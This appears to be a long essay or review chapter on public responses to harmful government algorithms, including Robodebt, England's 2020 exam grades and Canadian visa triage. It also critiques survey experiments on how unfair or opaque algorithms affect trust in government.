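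The hashtag #NotMyDebt first trended on 26 December, according to The Conversation's *The rise of Robodebt*. It brought Robodebt to many more people's attention but did not prompt the Ombudsman's investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records that the department received advance notice of that investigation on 20 December.

The activist Asher Wolf led the online campaign, and Lyndsey Jackson organised a website for it. RealKM's *NotMyDebt* (2019) dates the site to the New Year weekend. The site collected personal accounts, explained how to appeal and listed campaigns against the scheme. According to InfoconDB's *Resisting Algorithms of Mass Destruction*, Jackson built it with the government's own version of Drupal, a free program for running websites. SBS's *Meet the regional mums taking on the government's automated debt recovery scheme* reports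 that many volunteers were mothers who had taken time out of paid work, and that Jackson taught dozens of women web development as the stories came in.

A person with one false debt may suspect a mistake in their own records, but reading many similar accounts from students and casual workers makes a fault in the method seem more likely. Reporters could also use these accounts to find people to interview. On 6 January 2017 the Sydney Morning Herald published an article by Peter Martin that explained why averaging produced false debts. Martin added that demanding money without evidence of a debt would break the law.

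Officials were badly placed to respond. The department's head, Kathryn Campbell, was on leave from 22 December to 9 January, and its most senior specialist in benefits law was also on leave for much of that time. Barry Jackson, who stood in for Campbell, had a background in property and procurement. He asked whether averaging was in the law or only in the guidelines, and a colleague replied that finding out was "a very complex job". Karen Harfield, who was running the rollout, testified that she proposed declaring a major incident and that her superior angrily refused. The department paused the scheme that month to fix operational problems. It resumed it after the Ombudsman, whom an official had misled, found in April that the scheme complied with the law.

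The holiday season helped the Robodebt story get coverage but also made it easier to belittle. Campbell joked in a 2018 speech that departments should avoid launching things in January because there was little other news. Darren O'Donovan, a legal academic who commented for Guardian Australia, recalled that some editors treated Robodebt as a "welfare" or "summer" story.

A small group kept the Twitter discussion of Robodebt going after the summer. Until May 2017, about 100 accounts wrote roughly half of the posts, and some 10,000 others engaged with them. Strongly pro-Labor accounts, including those of prominent politicians, joined after Labor lost the May 2019 election. Once the Royal Commission began in August 2022, the early activists and other core participants started about 40% of all tweets on the subject. Dunlop's *The #RoboDebt Royal Commissioner thanks social media* quotes Holmes,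 who led the inquiry, calling the Twitter coverage of its hearings a "remarkably useful and important public service". Holmes found the traditional media's interest "patchy", with some honourable exceptions.

### Friendly outlets and private files

The government ran a media campaign of its own. Rachelle Miller, media adviser to the human services minister, Alan Tudge, told the inquiry that she planned to give "more friendly media" stories about people cheating the welfare system. She named The Australian, the tabloids, the television programme A Current Affair and talk radio stations such as 2GB. Tudge warned on A Current Affair that people with debts might go to prison. Fraud accounted for 0.1% of the debt raised in 2015–16 in his department's data, according to extracts from the Royal Commission's report reprinted on the blog North Coast Voices.

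On 26 January 2017 The Australian ran an article about Centrelink recipients with large debts. Tudge praised it on the radio that day as a significant story without mentioning that his office had supplied it. The Royal Commission objected to this secrecy. It also pointed out that the office had publicised large, legitimate debts but not the department's mistakes, which gave the impression that the system was working.

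*‘Shut this story down’* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that Tudge also asked for the Centrelink files of people who had appeared in critical stories. *Under pressure from PM to quell media crisis* (The Canberra Times) reports that privacy law stopped his office from answering their claims in detail until it found what Miller called a "loophole" for correcting the record. The best-known target was Andie Fox, a blogger who wrote in February 2017 that Centrelink had "terrorised" her over a debt linked to her former partner. The minister's office and the department both released details about her, and a newspaper published some of them. The Information Commissioner ruled in 2018 that this had not breached her privacy. The Royal Commission later called Tudge's use of recipients' information in the media an abuse of power.

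Miller testified that fewer people came forward after the release, "which was the intention". The Royal Commission concluded that the release was largely responsible for the drop in personal stories, though it accepted there might be other reasons. The researchers who followed the tweets write on snurb.info that the release inflamed the controversy. Both accounts are plausible, because activists and politicians could argue more loudly while recipients who depended on Centrelink kept quiet.

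Rhys Cauzzo, a 28-year-old whom Centrelink was pursuing for debts, died in January 2017. Senior officials similarly tried to distance the department from his death, and Tudge wrote to Cauzzo's mother that the department had handled the case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively". AAP's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports that the inquiry criticised executives for being more concerned with controlling the narrative than with whether the scheme was fair and legal.

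Two studies trace how the coverage changed. Coatney searched a news database for 2015 to 2024 and closely read 500 articles and videos for journalists' comments on their own work. She found that reporters increasingly challenged official messages and criticised their profession's earlier stories about welfare cheats. Because she selected journalists' reflections, her sample cannot show how common the critical reporting was. A University of New South Wales team compared 42 articles from 2016 and 2023. Scimex's *From 'cheats' to 'victims'* reports that the earlier articles mostly framed recipients as frauds, while the later ones described them as victims and quoted them far more often. The researchers attribute the change to advocacy and the voices of people with direct experience. But by 2023 the government had admitted fault and repaid the money, which would have changed the coverage even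 without a campaign.

### Results day in England

On 4 August 2020, Scotland published grades adjusted by a method similar to England's. Pupils protested, and the Scottish government restored the teachers' grades on 11 August. English pupils had seen that government back down by the time their own results came out on 13 August. They posted their grades online and demonstrated in several cities, and outside the education department in London they chanted an obscenity about the algorithm. Curtis Parfitt-Ford, a pupil in west London, threatened legal action with the help of the campaign group Foxglove. The dispute had to be settled in time for pupils to take up university places.

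Heaton, Nichele and colleagues (2023), in *The algorithm will screw you*, studied whom people blamed. They collected 18,239 English-language tweets from the UK, posted between 12 August and 3 September 2020, that contained phrases such as "A level algorithm" or "Ofqual algorithm". They used software to find words that were unusually common in the tweets and the words that appeared near them, then read examples closely to see who was described as doing what to whom. For example, "The algorithm is ruining lives" makes the algorithm the actor, whereas "students were downgraded" does not say who downgraded them.

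Early tweets mostly presented the algorithm as the actor. Tweets blaming Ofqual or the government became more frequent towards the end of the period. Pupils mostly appeared as people to whom something had happened. On 26 August, Prime Minister Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm". In the tweet with the most engagement that day (7,646 likes and retweets), the user asked who had set the parameters and answered "ministers".

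The study's search method limits what it can show about blame. The researchers collected only tweets that mentioned the algorithm, which excluded posts that simply called for the education secretary to resign, as well as most replies. This makes the algorithm look more prominent than it was in the whole debate. The researchers also give no count of tweets blaming each party, and their examples complicate the sequence. The tweet with by far the most engagement among those they give figures for (96,471 likes and retweets) called the formula Boris's algorithm, and they place it around the release of results. At least some of the public therefore connected the formula with the prime minister from the start.

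### Code, data and court records

Journalists and campaigners investigating benefit checks had few complainants to start from, because few people knew that a score had selected them. La Quadrature du Net obtained two older versions of the French score and published them in November 2023. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Le Monde published their own analysis the following month. Anyone with the code can invent a household, alter one fact, such as a lost job, and see how the score changes. Swedish reporters could not do this because the benefits agency refused to release its model, so they analysed the inspectorate's data on people the system had selected.

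Investigators can see from the code how a system weighs each fact, but not how many people it wrongly selects. Outcome data can show which groups face more false positives without establishing the cause. A full investigation needs both, as in Amsterdam.

In the United States, court cases provided much of the evidence. Steve Gray, who ran a legal clinic at the University of Michigan, and the Sugar Law Center noticed the same unexplained fraud findings in client after client. Ryan Felton wrote about them in 2015 for Metro Times, a Detroit weekly, and national coverage grew once the state's review began to show how many of the findings were wrong. The errors in the Arkansas formula emerged in litigation, and The Verge reported them to a national audience in 2018. Court cases are slow and depend on lawyers who represent clients for free, but they produce sworn testimony that an agency cannot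 easily dismiss as anecdote.

### Guessing at the rules in Canada

People also use social media to work out what an agency wants from them. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications made abroad. The software can approve part of an application, but only officers can refuse one, and they do not see the sorting rules. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's published assessment of this system, and a review by the National Research Council, with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

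Researchers collected 3,227 posts from five forums, from June 2021 to September 2025. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, three of which concerned visitor visas specifically: refusals, waiting times and when to apply. These three topics made up about 5% of the collection, or roughly 160 posts, which the researchers read and coded by hand.

The reviewers had praised the model as simple and clear, but applicants were still guessing. One post described a traveller who reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour stopover in Canada. The refusal letter said the traveller's finances were insufficient, and the poster asked whether this was "not enough". Other users recommended proof of property or a letter from an employer granting leave. The researchers use the term "epistemic asymmetry" for this gap between what the institution can explain and what applicants can find out.

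Applicants suspected that the same rules worked differently depending on their passport, earlier visas or country of application, while the official documents emphasised uniform procedure. The department's assessment rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact" and hardly considered the consequences of delay. One woman, for example, wanted her parents with her for a birth in November and feared that another refusal would damage later applications.

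Reddit users develop what researchers call folk theories, informal explanations of a system based on experience and other people's stories. Some of these theories are poorly reasoned. One user argued that a normal visa should take half the official processing time because that time was an average of all applications. Das and colleagues warn that shared advice helps people with common cases more than those with unusual ones. It may also tempt applicants to shape or misstate their circumstances, which would lead officers to check more files and make everyone wait longer.

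These risks are plausible, but the researchers did not test whether the advice was wrong or whether anyone followed it. Applicants rarely wrote about the software, and officers made the refusals that troubled them. The posts are therefore better evidence of how unexplained decisions affect people than of how they react to algorithms. The researchers do not treat the posts as representative of public opinion.

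### Does blaming the algorithm protect officials?

Critics often suspect that officials use the word "algorithm" to avoid responsibility. Johnson's "mutant algorithm" is a good example, because it suggests that the formula went wrong by itself, even though the education secretary had told Ofqual to keep grades close to those of earlier years. The phrase was poorly received on Twitter. In an earlier analysis of the same tweets, the language was most negative on 26 August, the day he used it, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because people were repeating "mutant", which is itself a negative word.

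Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, and Jonathan Slater, the education department's most senior civil servant, lost their posts within weeks, while Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, stayed for another year. Williamson had appeared to blame Ofqual more than the formula, and had stressed that he did not know the scale of the problem.

While Robodebt was running, Australian ministers insisted that it worked, so they did not blame the computer. The nickname centred the story on a robot, but the inquiry still traced decisions to named ministers and officials. In the Netherlands, people blamed the state before they had heard much about a model. In Michigan, most of the accused claimants did not know that their cases had been decided by a computer program.

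These cases therefore offer little support for the claim, at least as an account of public anger. But they are the cases that investigators pursued. If an agency did escape responsibility by blaming a computer, there might be no inquiry or scandal to study. Survey experiments can avoid this problem by showing people the same harm with and without an algorithm.

### Does it matter who is harmed?

The English case supports the idea that disputes get more attention when they affect people with influence. Exam results concerned families of every class. Heaton and colleagues cite a survey of 583 pupils, with 53 further interviews, which found that pupils from all types of school felt the process placed little value on them as individuals. The government reversed course in four days. Dutch parents on low and middle incomes, many of them from migrant families, waited years before their cases made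 headlines.

When people learned of a decision and how much they knew about it seem to explain press attention better than their status does. Robodebt's targets were welfare recipients, whom ministers had been calling cheats, yet they had national attention soon after the full launch. Patients waiting for a liver are a very sympathetic group, but their dispute took five years to reach the national press. English pupils received their results on the same morning and could compare each one with a teacher's judgement. Robodebt recipients got letters stating a sum of money, sent in large numbers over a few months. Liver patients could not see who had ranked above them, and French households did not know that they had a score.

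Status may matter more for how politicians respond once they know. Miller testified that the minister's office thought the critical outlets' readers mostly voted Labor or Greens, "so we were not losing any votes". By contrast, many parents of English pupils had voted for the government, and its MPs were hearing from them. Ministers could also reverse the grades at little immediate cost to the budget, whereas ending Robodebt meant giving up savings the Australian government had already counted. The two explanations are hard to separate with so few cases.

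### Errors and exaggeration

Campaigners sometimes chose poor examples. Fox became a symbol of Robodebt, but the Royal Commission noted that the scheme had not raised her debt. Her case was relevant because it showed how the government treated a critic.

Figures spread on social media without their definitions. A tweet with 2,931 likes and retweets claimed that the algorithm had downgraded a quarter of state school pupils and a tenth of private school pupils. These rates can hardly both be right, because the model lowered 39.1% of all grades. The tweet understated how many pupils were affected but gave a striking ratio between the two groups. Simplified accounts can also persist after a dispute ends. Heaton and colleagues themselves write that pupils ended up with their teachers' grades, when in fact each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's.

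Ministers' errors were more damaging, because people deciding whether to dispute a debt might believe them. Stuart Robert, who was responsible for Centrelink in 2019, publicly claimed that 99.2% of the debts were correct. The inquiry could reach such a figure only by counting as wrong just the debts that a tribunal had changed. Officials' internal reviews had revised about 16% of debts. Robert's figure also counted a debt as correct if the person had not appealed. The Royal Commission called one of his statements untrue and another misleading at best.

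### Trust at second hand

Most Australians never received a Robodebt notice, so what they thought of Centrelink depended partly on what they read and watched. Terry Flew, a communication scholar at the University of Sydney, studies mediated trust, or how communication through news media and digital platforms affects trust in institutions. In the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *The other cost of Robodebt*, Flew argues that the scheme damaged trust in government, automation and the media, most of all among people who depend on welfare services.

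Flew attributes the scandal to interests, ideas and institutions. The government wanted to cut spending and could rely on media suspicion of welfare recipients. Officials believed automated decisions would be better than those of public servants. Departments then set aside their own rules and united against critics. The Royal Commission also concluded that the scheme had "undermined trust in government", but neither it nor Flew's article gives survey figures showing a fall in trust, and the national trust survey began too late to provide them.

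If trust is mediated by news coverage, a national average might hide an effect. In early 2017, readers of The Australian could have concluded that Centrelink was catching cheats, while Guardian Australia readers learned that it was inventing debts. If the first group's trust rose while the second's fell, the average could stay the same. A survey could separate these changes by recording where people got their news and interviewing the same people before and after such coverage. The Dutch marks point to a similar influence, since opinion of the benefits agency fell in 2021 mostly among people it had never accused. Dutch coverage was by then far less divided than Australia's had been in 2017, which may be one reason the fall showed up in the average.

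## Experiments on how unfair algorithms change people's view of government

Survey experiments, which show people randomly chosen versions of a case, can address questions the Dutch and Australian surveys do not answer, such as whether an unfair algorithm does more damage to trust than an equally unfair official. They are much worse at showing how long the damage lasts.

Researchers usually give the size of an effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers are spread. If a text about bias lowers trust by a third of a standard deviation, and answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read the text has more trust in the system than 37 of every 100 people who did not read it. If the text had no effect, that number would be 50.

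### Bias, secrecy and the missing human

Schiff, Schiff and Pierson, in *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 1,460 American adults in June 2019. About half read that their local health and human services department used an algorithm to estimate a child's risk of abuse or neglect. The rest read that their local court used one to estimate whether a detainee would miss trial. Some people in each half read only this description. Others also read that the algorithm was biased, that even the officials using it couldn't see how it worked, or that people lost contact with a human official who could respond to them.

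Respondents then gave three ratings from −10 to 10. The table shows how far each fault lowered them, compared with the plain description.

| Fault described | Feelings about the government's use of it | Trust in its decisions | Expected quality of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.58 |
| Lack of transparency | −1.09 | −0.84 | −1.05 |
| Lack of human contact | −0.78 | −0.41 | −0.73 |

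Bias lowered feelings and expected quality by about a third of a standard deviation, and lack of transparency lowered them by roughly a fifth. For lack of human contact, only the fall in feelings was clearly larger than chance would produce. The effects of bias and lack of transparency differ by about half a point, and each estimate has a standard error of almost 0.4, so it is uncertain which effect is larger.

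The researchers had expected people to worry more about children than about detainees, but the difference was not significant. Conservatives initially liked the algorithms more than liberals did, but the faults lowered both groups' ratings by similar amounts. This is evidence that people on both political sides dislike biased systems.

However, the experiment measured trust in the algorithm's decisions, not in the department or the court. Someone could distrust the algorithm and still think well of the institution using it. Every version included an algorithm, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have rated a biased official as badly. The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where workers tend to be younger and more liberal than the general population.

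Other experiments have found a different ranking of these values. Hüning, Mechtenberg and colleagues (2022) asked 2,864 people in the UK about AI that advises criminal courts. They varied the balance between avoiding discrimination and using more information, how much authority the system had, and whether its code was open. Only the openness of the code significantly changed people's attitudes. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) reports experiments in which about 9,000 people chose between pairs of decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic, for bail and bank loans. Each decision-maker's profile gave its rate of crime or loan default and its false positive rates for white and minority people. Respondents cared most about the crime or default rate and least about the gap between the two false positive rates.

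These findings are compatible. People in the 2019 American experiment learned that a system was biased and had nothing to weigh against the bias, whereas Bansak and Paulson's respondents had to give up something to get fairness. They also had to notice the gap themselves by comparing two percentages, which probably led them to give it less weight. An agency that admits to bias can expect disapproval, but the same citizens may still prefer the biased system if it seems to work better.

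### Efficiency first, risks later

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how learning about AI's drawbacks affects the appeal of its efficiency. They recruited 1,201 people in the UK through Prolific, an online research panel, and matched the sample to the population by sex, age and politics. Each person read three texts, on tax administration, welfare claims and risk assessment in bail decisions, and answered the same questions after each.

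Some texts described officials doing the work as they do now. Others described AI taking over routine tasks and the benefits that followed. The rest also described these benefits, but added a paragraph about one of three risks: that the government would lose the staff and skills to manage without AI, that people could not properly challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how the AI reached them.

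The purely favourable text raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, or 0.36 standard deviations. It also raised people's sense of having lost control from 4.14 to about 4.50 on a scale from 1 to 7. All three risk paragraphs raised that sense to around 5.4 and brought trust below the level for human officials, even though readers had seen the same benefits. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

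Wuttke and colleagues describe a "failure by success", in which early gains win support for AI and wider use then exposes problems that undermine that support. The evidence that trust fell is stronger than the evidence that it rose. One of the two trust questions asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read a text saying that AI brings efficiency, so part of the rise may only reflect that text.

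It is also odd that three different risks had almost identical effects. People may mind each of them equally, or they may have reacted to any warning about AI in government. In the second case, we can learn little from the experiment about which fault matters. A fourth paragraph with a milder or irrelevant criticism would have helped to separate these explanations.

A pre-test with 301 people suggests that readers understood the texts. Those who read about unchallengeable decisions agreed less, by 0.9 points, that they could effectively contest unfair treatment by the state. The loss of trust from that version of the text fits Tyler's account, in which people want a chance to give their side. But none of the texts described anyone receiving an unfair decision, so the experiment tested the effect of weak safeguards, not of harm.

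Each person's three answers may also have influenced one another. Somebody who first read a warning about bail could still have felt uneasy when reading a text about human tax officials. This would make the measured gaps smaller than the true ones.

### Openly favouring disadvantaged groups

An agency that finds its algorithm unfair to a group could remove the bias, or go further and give that group priority. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked 1,193 people about these choices in two experiments. One was about a program that helped companies decide whom to interview, and the other was about a program that advised courts on bail.

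Some participants read only that the algorithm had learned from past human decisions. Others also read that it treated similar people alike whatever their group, that it favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination, or that it favoured historically privileged groups. People across the political spectrum and of different races and genders liked equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged.

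Participants disagreed about whether algorithms should favour disadvantaged groups. In hiring, liberals rated this as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives thought it as unfair as discrimination. In bail decisions, racial minorities approved of it, but the dominant racial group did not. The texts never named the groups, so participants had to decide for themselves who was disadvantaged. Lima and colleagues found that these judgements helped to explain the disagreement. Telling some participants beforehand that the system had a history of injustice made no difference.

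Amsterdam's reweighted fraud model lies between these versions, since the city meant to remove a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants, not give them priority. The experiment suggests that residents would mostly support that goal if they understood it as equal treatment, but would be divided if they saw it as preference. It does not show how either view would affect trust in the city, because the questions were about the algorithm and only the bail experiment involved a public body.

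### An unfair algorithm or an unfair official

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, whose participants included a sample of technology workers. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the organisation responsible. The researchers' explanation is that people attribute a prejudiced motive to a human who rejects women, but not to a program that does. The manuscript version, *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination*, reports that people were also less likely to find the company legally liable.

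*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people hold public organisations less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by people. The 2,483 respondents in the Netherlands did not. This does not prove that there is no difference, but a sample of this size should usually detect a gap of little more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Automating decisions would therefore probably reduce the blame an agency receives for discrimination only slightly, if at all.

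The two results may differ because one concerned companies and the other public services. Citizens may expect a public body to treat them equally whatever its motives, and so care less whether a prejudiced person was involved. A benefits scandal involving an algorithm also brought down the Dutch government, so Dutch respondents may have learned to focus on the officials who chose the software rather than on the software itself. An experiment with the same texts in several countries could test that explanation.

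Dutch respondents assigned more responsibility to the public organisation when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside party had. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing could therefore leave a gap in accountability. The distinction can mislead, as in the case of Michigan's fraud system, where a private company wrote the software but the agency set its rules.

These experiments measure anger and judgments of responsibility, which can change independently of trust. A person might feel no anger at a faulty program and still decide never to apply for that benefit again.

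### Whether distrust spreads

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found in *Algorithmic Transference* that people generalised a government algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalised an official's failure to other officials. Their 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, included cases about disability and unemployment benefits, fraud checks and consumer complaints, and some used real news articles.

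Longoni and colleagues attribute people's readiness to generalize from one algorithm's mistake to a tendency to see members of an unfamiliar group as all alike. They asked 300 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far various agents belonged to the same group as themselves. Human agents averaged 5.34 and algorithms 1.86. If all algorithms seem alike, a mistake by one looks like evidence about the rest, while one clerk's carelessness is little evidence about another clerk.

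The researchers consider this an overgeneralisation because agencies buy or build their systems separately. That is often true, but the public may sometimes be right. Other states could buy products based on Michigan's fraud software, so its failure was evidence about those products. People who know nothing about an agency's software have little other evidence to judge it by.

Longoni and colleagues report that the effect went beyond opinions of software and could reduce people's willingness to apply for public services and their trust in government. This would matter because someone put off by news about disability benefits might miss out on unemployment benefit they are entitled to. Most of the studies had about 100 people in each group, enough to detect only fairly large differences reliably. The researchers partly made up for this by repeating the test many times and publishing their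 plans in advance.

The spread of distrust from one algorithm to another is different from its spread between agencies. In *Repairing Trust in Public Sector Agencies*, a review of research on how organisations recover from failures, Gillespie and Daly conclude that distrust can pass from a government to its agencies, and that a bad experience with one agency can damage trust in the government. The UK experiment supports part of this, because a text about one service changed participants' answers about the government as a whole. It did not measure trust in the tax or welfare office, so it cannot show whether the damage was greater there.

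In a direct test, researchers would tell participants about an unfair score at a benefits agency, then ask one group how much they trust an office that uses scores and another group how much they trust an office that does not. If only the office that uses scores lost trust, people would be generalising about algorithms, and if both did, they would be generalising about the state.

### Dutch civil servants after the scandal

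In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) studied officials who had just lived through a real scandal, which makes their evidence rarer. Participants acted as members of a school board that had three teachers on trial contracts and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half read that an algorithm had produced the score and half that consultants had.

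The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants who dropped that teacher were following the score over the personnel officer's judgment. For some participants, that teacher had a common Moroccan surname instead of a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust a low score more readily when it matches a stereotype, a tendency they call selective adherence.

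| Share who dropped the teacher with the lowest score | Citizens, March 2020 | Civil servants, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with a Dutch name | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher with a Moroccan name | 12.3% | 5.0% |
| Score from consultants | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Score from an algorithm | 10.8% | 4.8% |

The participants were 904 citizens and 1,345 civil servants, and the comparison of names covers only participants of Dutch descent. Citizens were more willing to follow a bad score against the teacher with the Moroccan name, whether it came from an algorithm or from consultants. This result is not very secure, because a gap of that size in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Civil servants showed the opposite pattern. They also followed the algorithm significantly less often than the consultants, while citizens treated the two much the same.

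The civil servants answered between 2 and 22 February 2021, within weeks of the cabinet's resignation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them alert to ethnic discrimination and to faulty algorithms. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms.

Among citizens the Moroccan name raised the share by 3.7 points, and among civil servants it lowered the share by 3.3. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a difference that large between the two groups less than 1% of the time. Civil servants favoured the teacher with the Moroccan name, which looks more like deliberate caution than the result of better professional training. Training could explain why they did not discriminate against that teacher, but it should have led them to treat the two teachers equally.

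The researchers support their explanation of the algorithm result mainly with the finding that reluctance to follow the algorithm was weaker among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used such systems. In that group, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, a gap well within chance. But the group is small, and a result that could be chance in one group does not show that the two groups differ. If the 498 were split between the two versions in the same proportion as everyone else, about 3.6% of the better-informed civil servants followed the algorithm and 8.6% the consultants, a gap of 5 points compared with 1.9 in the less-informed group. Even if knowledge made no difference, the two gaps would differ by at least this much more than a quarter of the time.

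This comparison concerns the algorithm and does not explain the result on names. The explanation for that result rests mainly on timing. Civil servants may have changed their views, or they may have known which answer looked good in a survey run by a government-owned panel a few weeks after a discrimination scandal. The researchers recognise this problem but prefer the explanation that people had genuinely learned something. Their data cannot separate the two explanations, and the scandal could have caused both effects.

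The samples also differed in other ways. The civil servants were on average 55 years old and mostly men. For all of them, but only some of the citizens, the teacher with the lowest score had the best written assessment. This could explain why fewer civil servants followed the score overall, but it is harder to see how it would reverse the effect of a name.

The scandal remains a plausible explanation, especially for the new suspicion of algorithms. Interviewing the same officials before and after would have tested it properly. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also acknowledge that they cannot say how long any learning lasted. If their explanation is right, harm at the tax authority made officials in other services warier of a teaching score that had nothing to do with childcare benefit. That spread of distrust may have been useful, because it encouraged people to check the score against other evidence.

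### Explanation, apology and compensation

Gillespie and Daly divide trust into beliefs about an organisation's ability, its care for people and its integrity. A failure can damage any of these beliefs, and which one it damages affects what a remedy can do. A faulty formula casts doubt on an agency's ability, and explaining how the agency fixed it might restore confidence. If officials kept using the formula after warnings, people would doubt their honesty or concern, and a technical explanation would not address those doubts.

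The review recommends that an organisation trying to repair trust respond quickly and with empathy, investigate what happened, make amends, change its rules or leaders, and let outsiders check the result. It advises against naming a culprit in the first response before anyone knows the cause. Experiments have found that silence does not repair trust. They also suggest that trust in groups is harder to repair than trust in individuals, which is discouraging for large agencies.

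Much of the underlying research does not distinguish public agencies from companies, even though people who need income support cannot go elsewhere as dissatisfied customers usually can. Gillespie and Daly cite research finding that this kind of dependence made people's emotional reactions worse but also gave them more reason to want the relationship repaired. Their review uses Robodebt as an example of serious damage to public trust, but that damage cannot be confirmed from Australia's national survey.

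*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2023 Belgian online experiment in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust or support for a policy. People's existing trust in government and their worries about privacy were better predictors. The review also cites a 2024 survey in Portugal that found transparency and strong regulation mattered most for building trust. These results are compatible, because a promise of ethical conduct is much weaker than access to the reasons for a decision.

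None of these experiments tested an explanation given to someone an algorithm had already wronged. An individual explanation might help where a general statement does not, for example by showing a parent which record was wrong and that the agency had corrected it. It might also make things worse if it revealed that the agency had relied on nationality.

The review recommends that apologies admit wrongdoing, express regret and accept responsibility. It groups apology with compensation and punishment as ways of making amends, but the evidence on algorithmic harm does not show how much each contributes. Real cases cannot show this either, because governments tend to combine these measures, as Australia's did after Robodebt.

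Gillespie and Daly describe an "appraisal gap" in which victims tend to blame the organisation as a whole, while people inside it tend to blame a few colleagues. Findings against two named Robodebt officials might therefore reassure public servants more than the people who received false debts.

An agency that owes people compensation could use the payments to test whether explanations and apologies improve trust. It could pay everyone on time and randomly send each person a short notice, an explanation of the error in their case, or that explanation with an apology from a named official. It could then compare the groups' trust in a survey a year later. Services Australia expects some Robodebt payments to start only in 2028, so it still has time to run this experiment.

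### Invented cases, answered once

Most people in these experiments read about an agency that had done nothing to them, then answered questions a few minutes later. In the UK study, the continue button stayed locked for 30 seconds to make sure people read the text, and the whole survey took a median of six and a half minutes. Nobody checked later whether the lower trust had lasted. Participants may have forgotten the text within hours, whereas a false debt can affect a family for years.

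The texts also present the fault as a fact. In reality, an agency usually denies the fault, as Australian ministers did, and the public hears competing claims before an inquiry settles the matter. People may therefore react more strongly to an experiment than to the early stages of a dispute, but less strongly than to repeated news reports about evicted parents. The objection does not establish whether the experiments exaggerate or understate the damage.

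Wuttke and colleagues answer part of the objection by giving today's respondents the information that wider use of AI would probably reveal. This is a reasonable way to anticipate which arguments will affect trust, but it does not show that people will hear or remember those arguments.

The experiments are meant to identify causes, and random assignment rules out the other events that affect surveys taken around a real scandal. Some of the research also comes closer to real events. Longoni, Cian and Kyung used published news stories, and the Dutch civil servants had recently seen a cabinet fall. Experiments with invented cases can show that an unfair or secretive system lowers people's ratings of government, but the yearly Dutch ratings are better evidence of how long the drop lasts.

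The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that its 2025 trust survey included a new question on government agencies' use of AI, and that most people were sceptical. If the OECD repeats the question, the answers will show whether attitudes change as more agencies adopt AI, but not why.

Asking all 1,201 UK participants in an existing experiment the trust questions again a month later would cost only about £1,080 at the original rate of £0.90 each, plus the panel's fees. Some would drop out, and the researchers would have to check that those who remained were similar across the versions. The researchers had told participants that the scenarios were hypothetical, which could weaken any lasting effect, so a follow-up would work best with true reports about real agencies.
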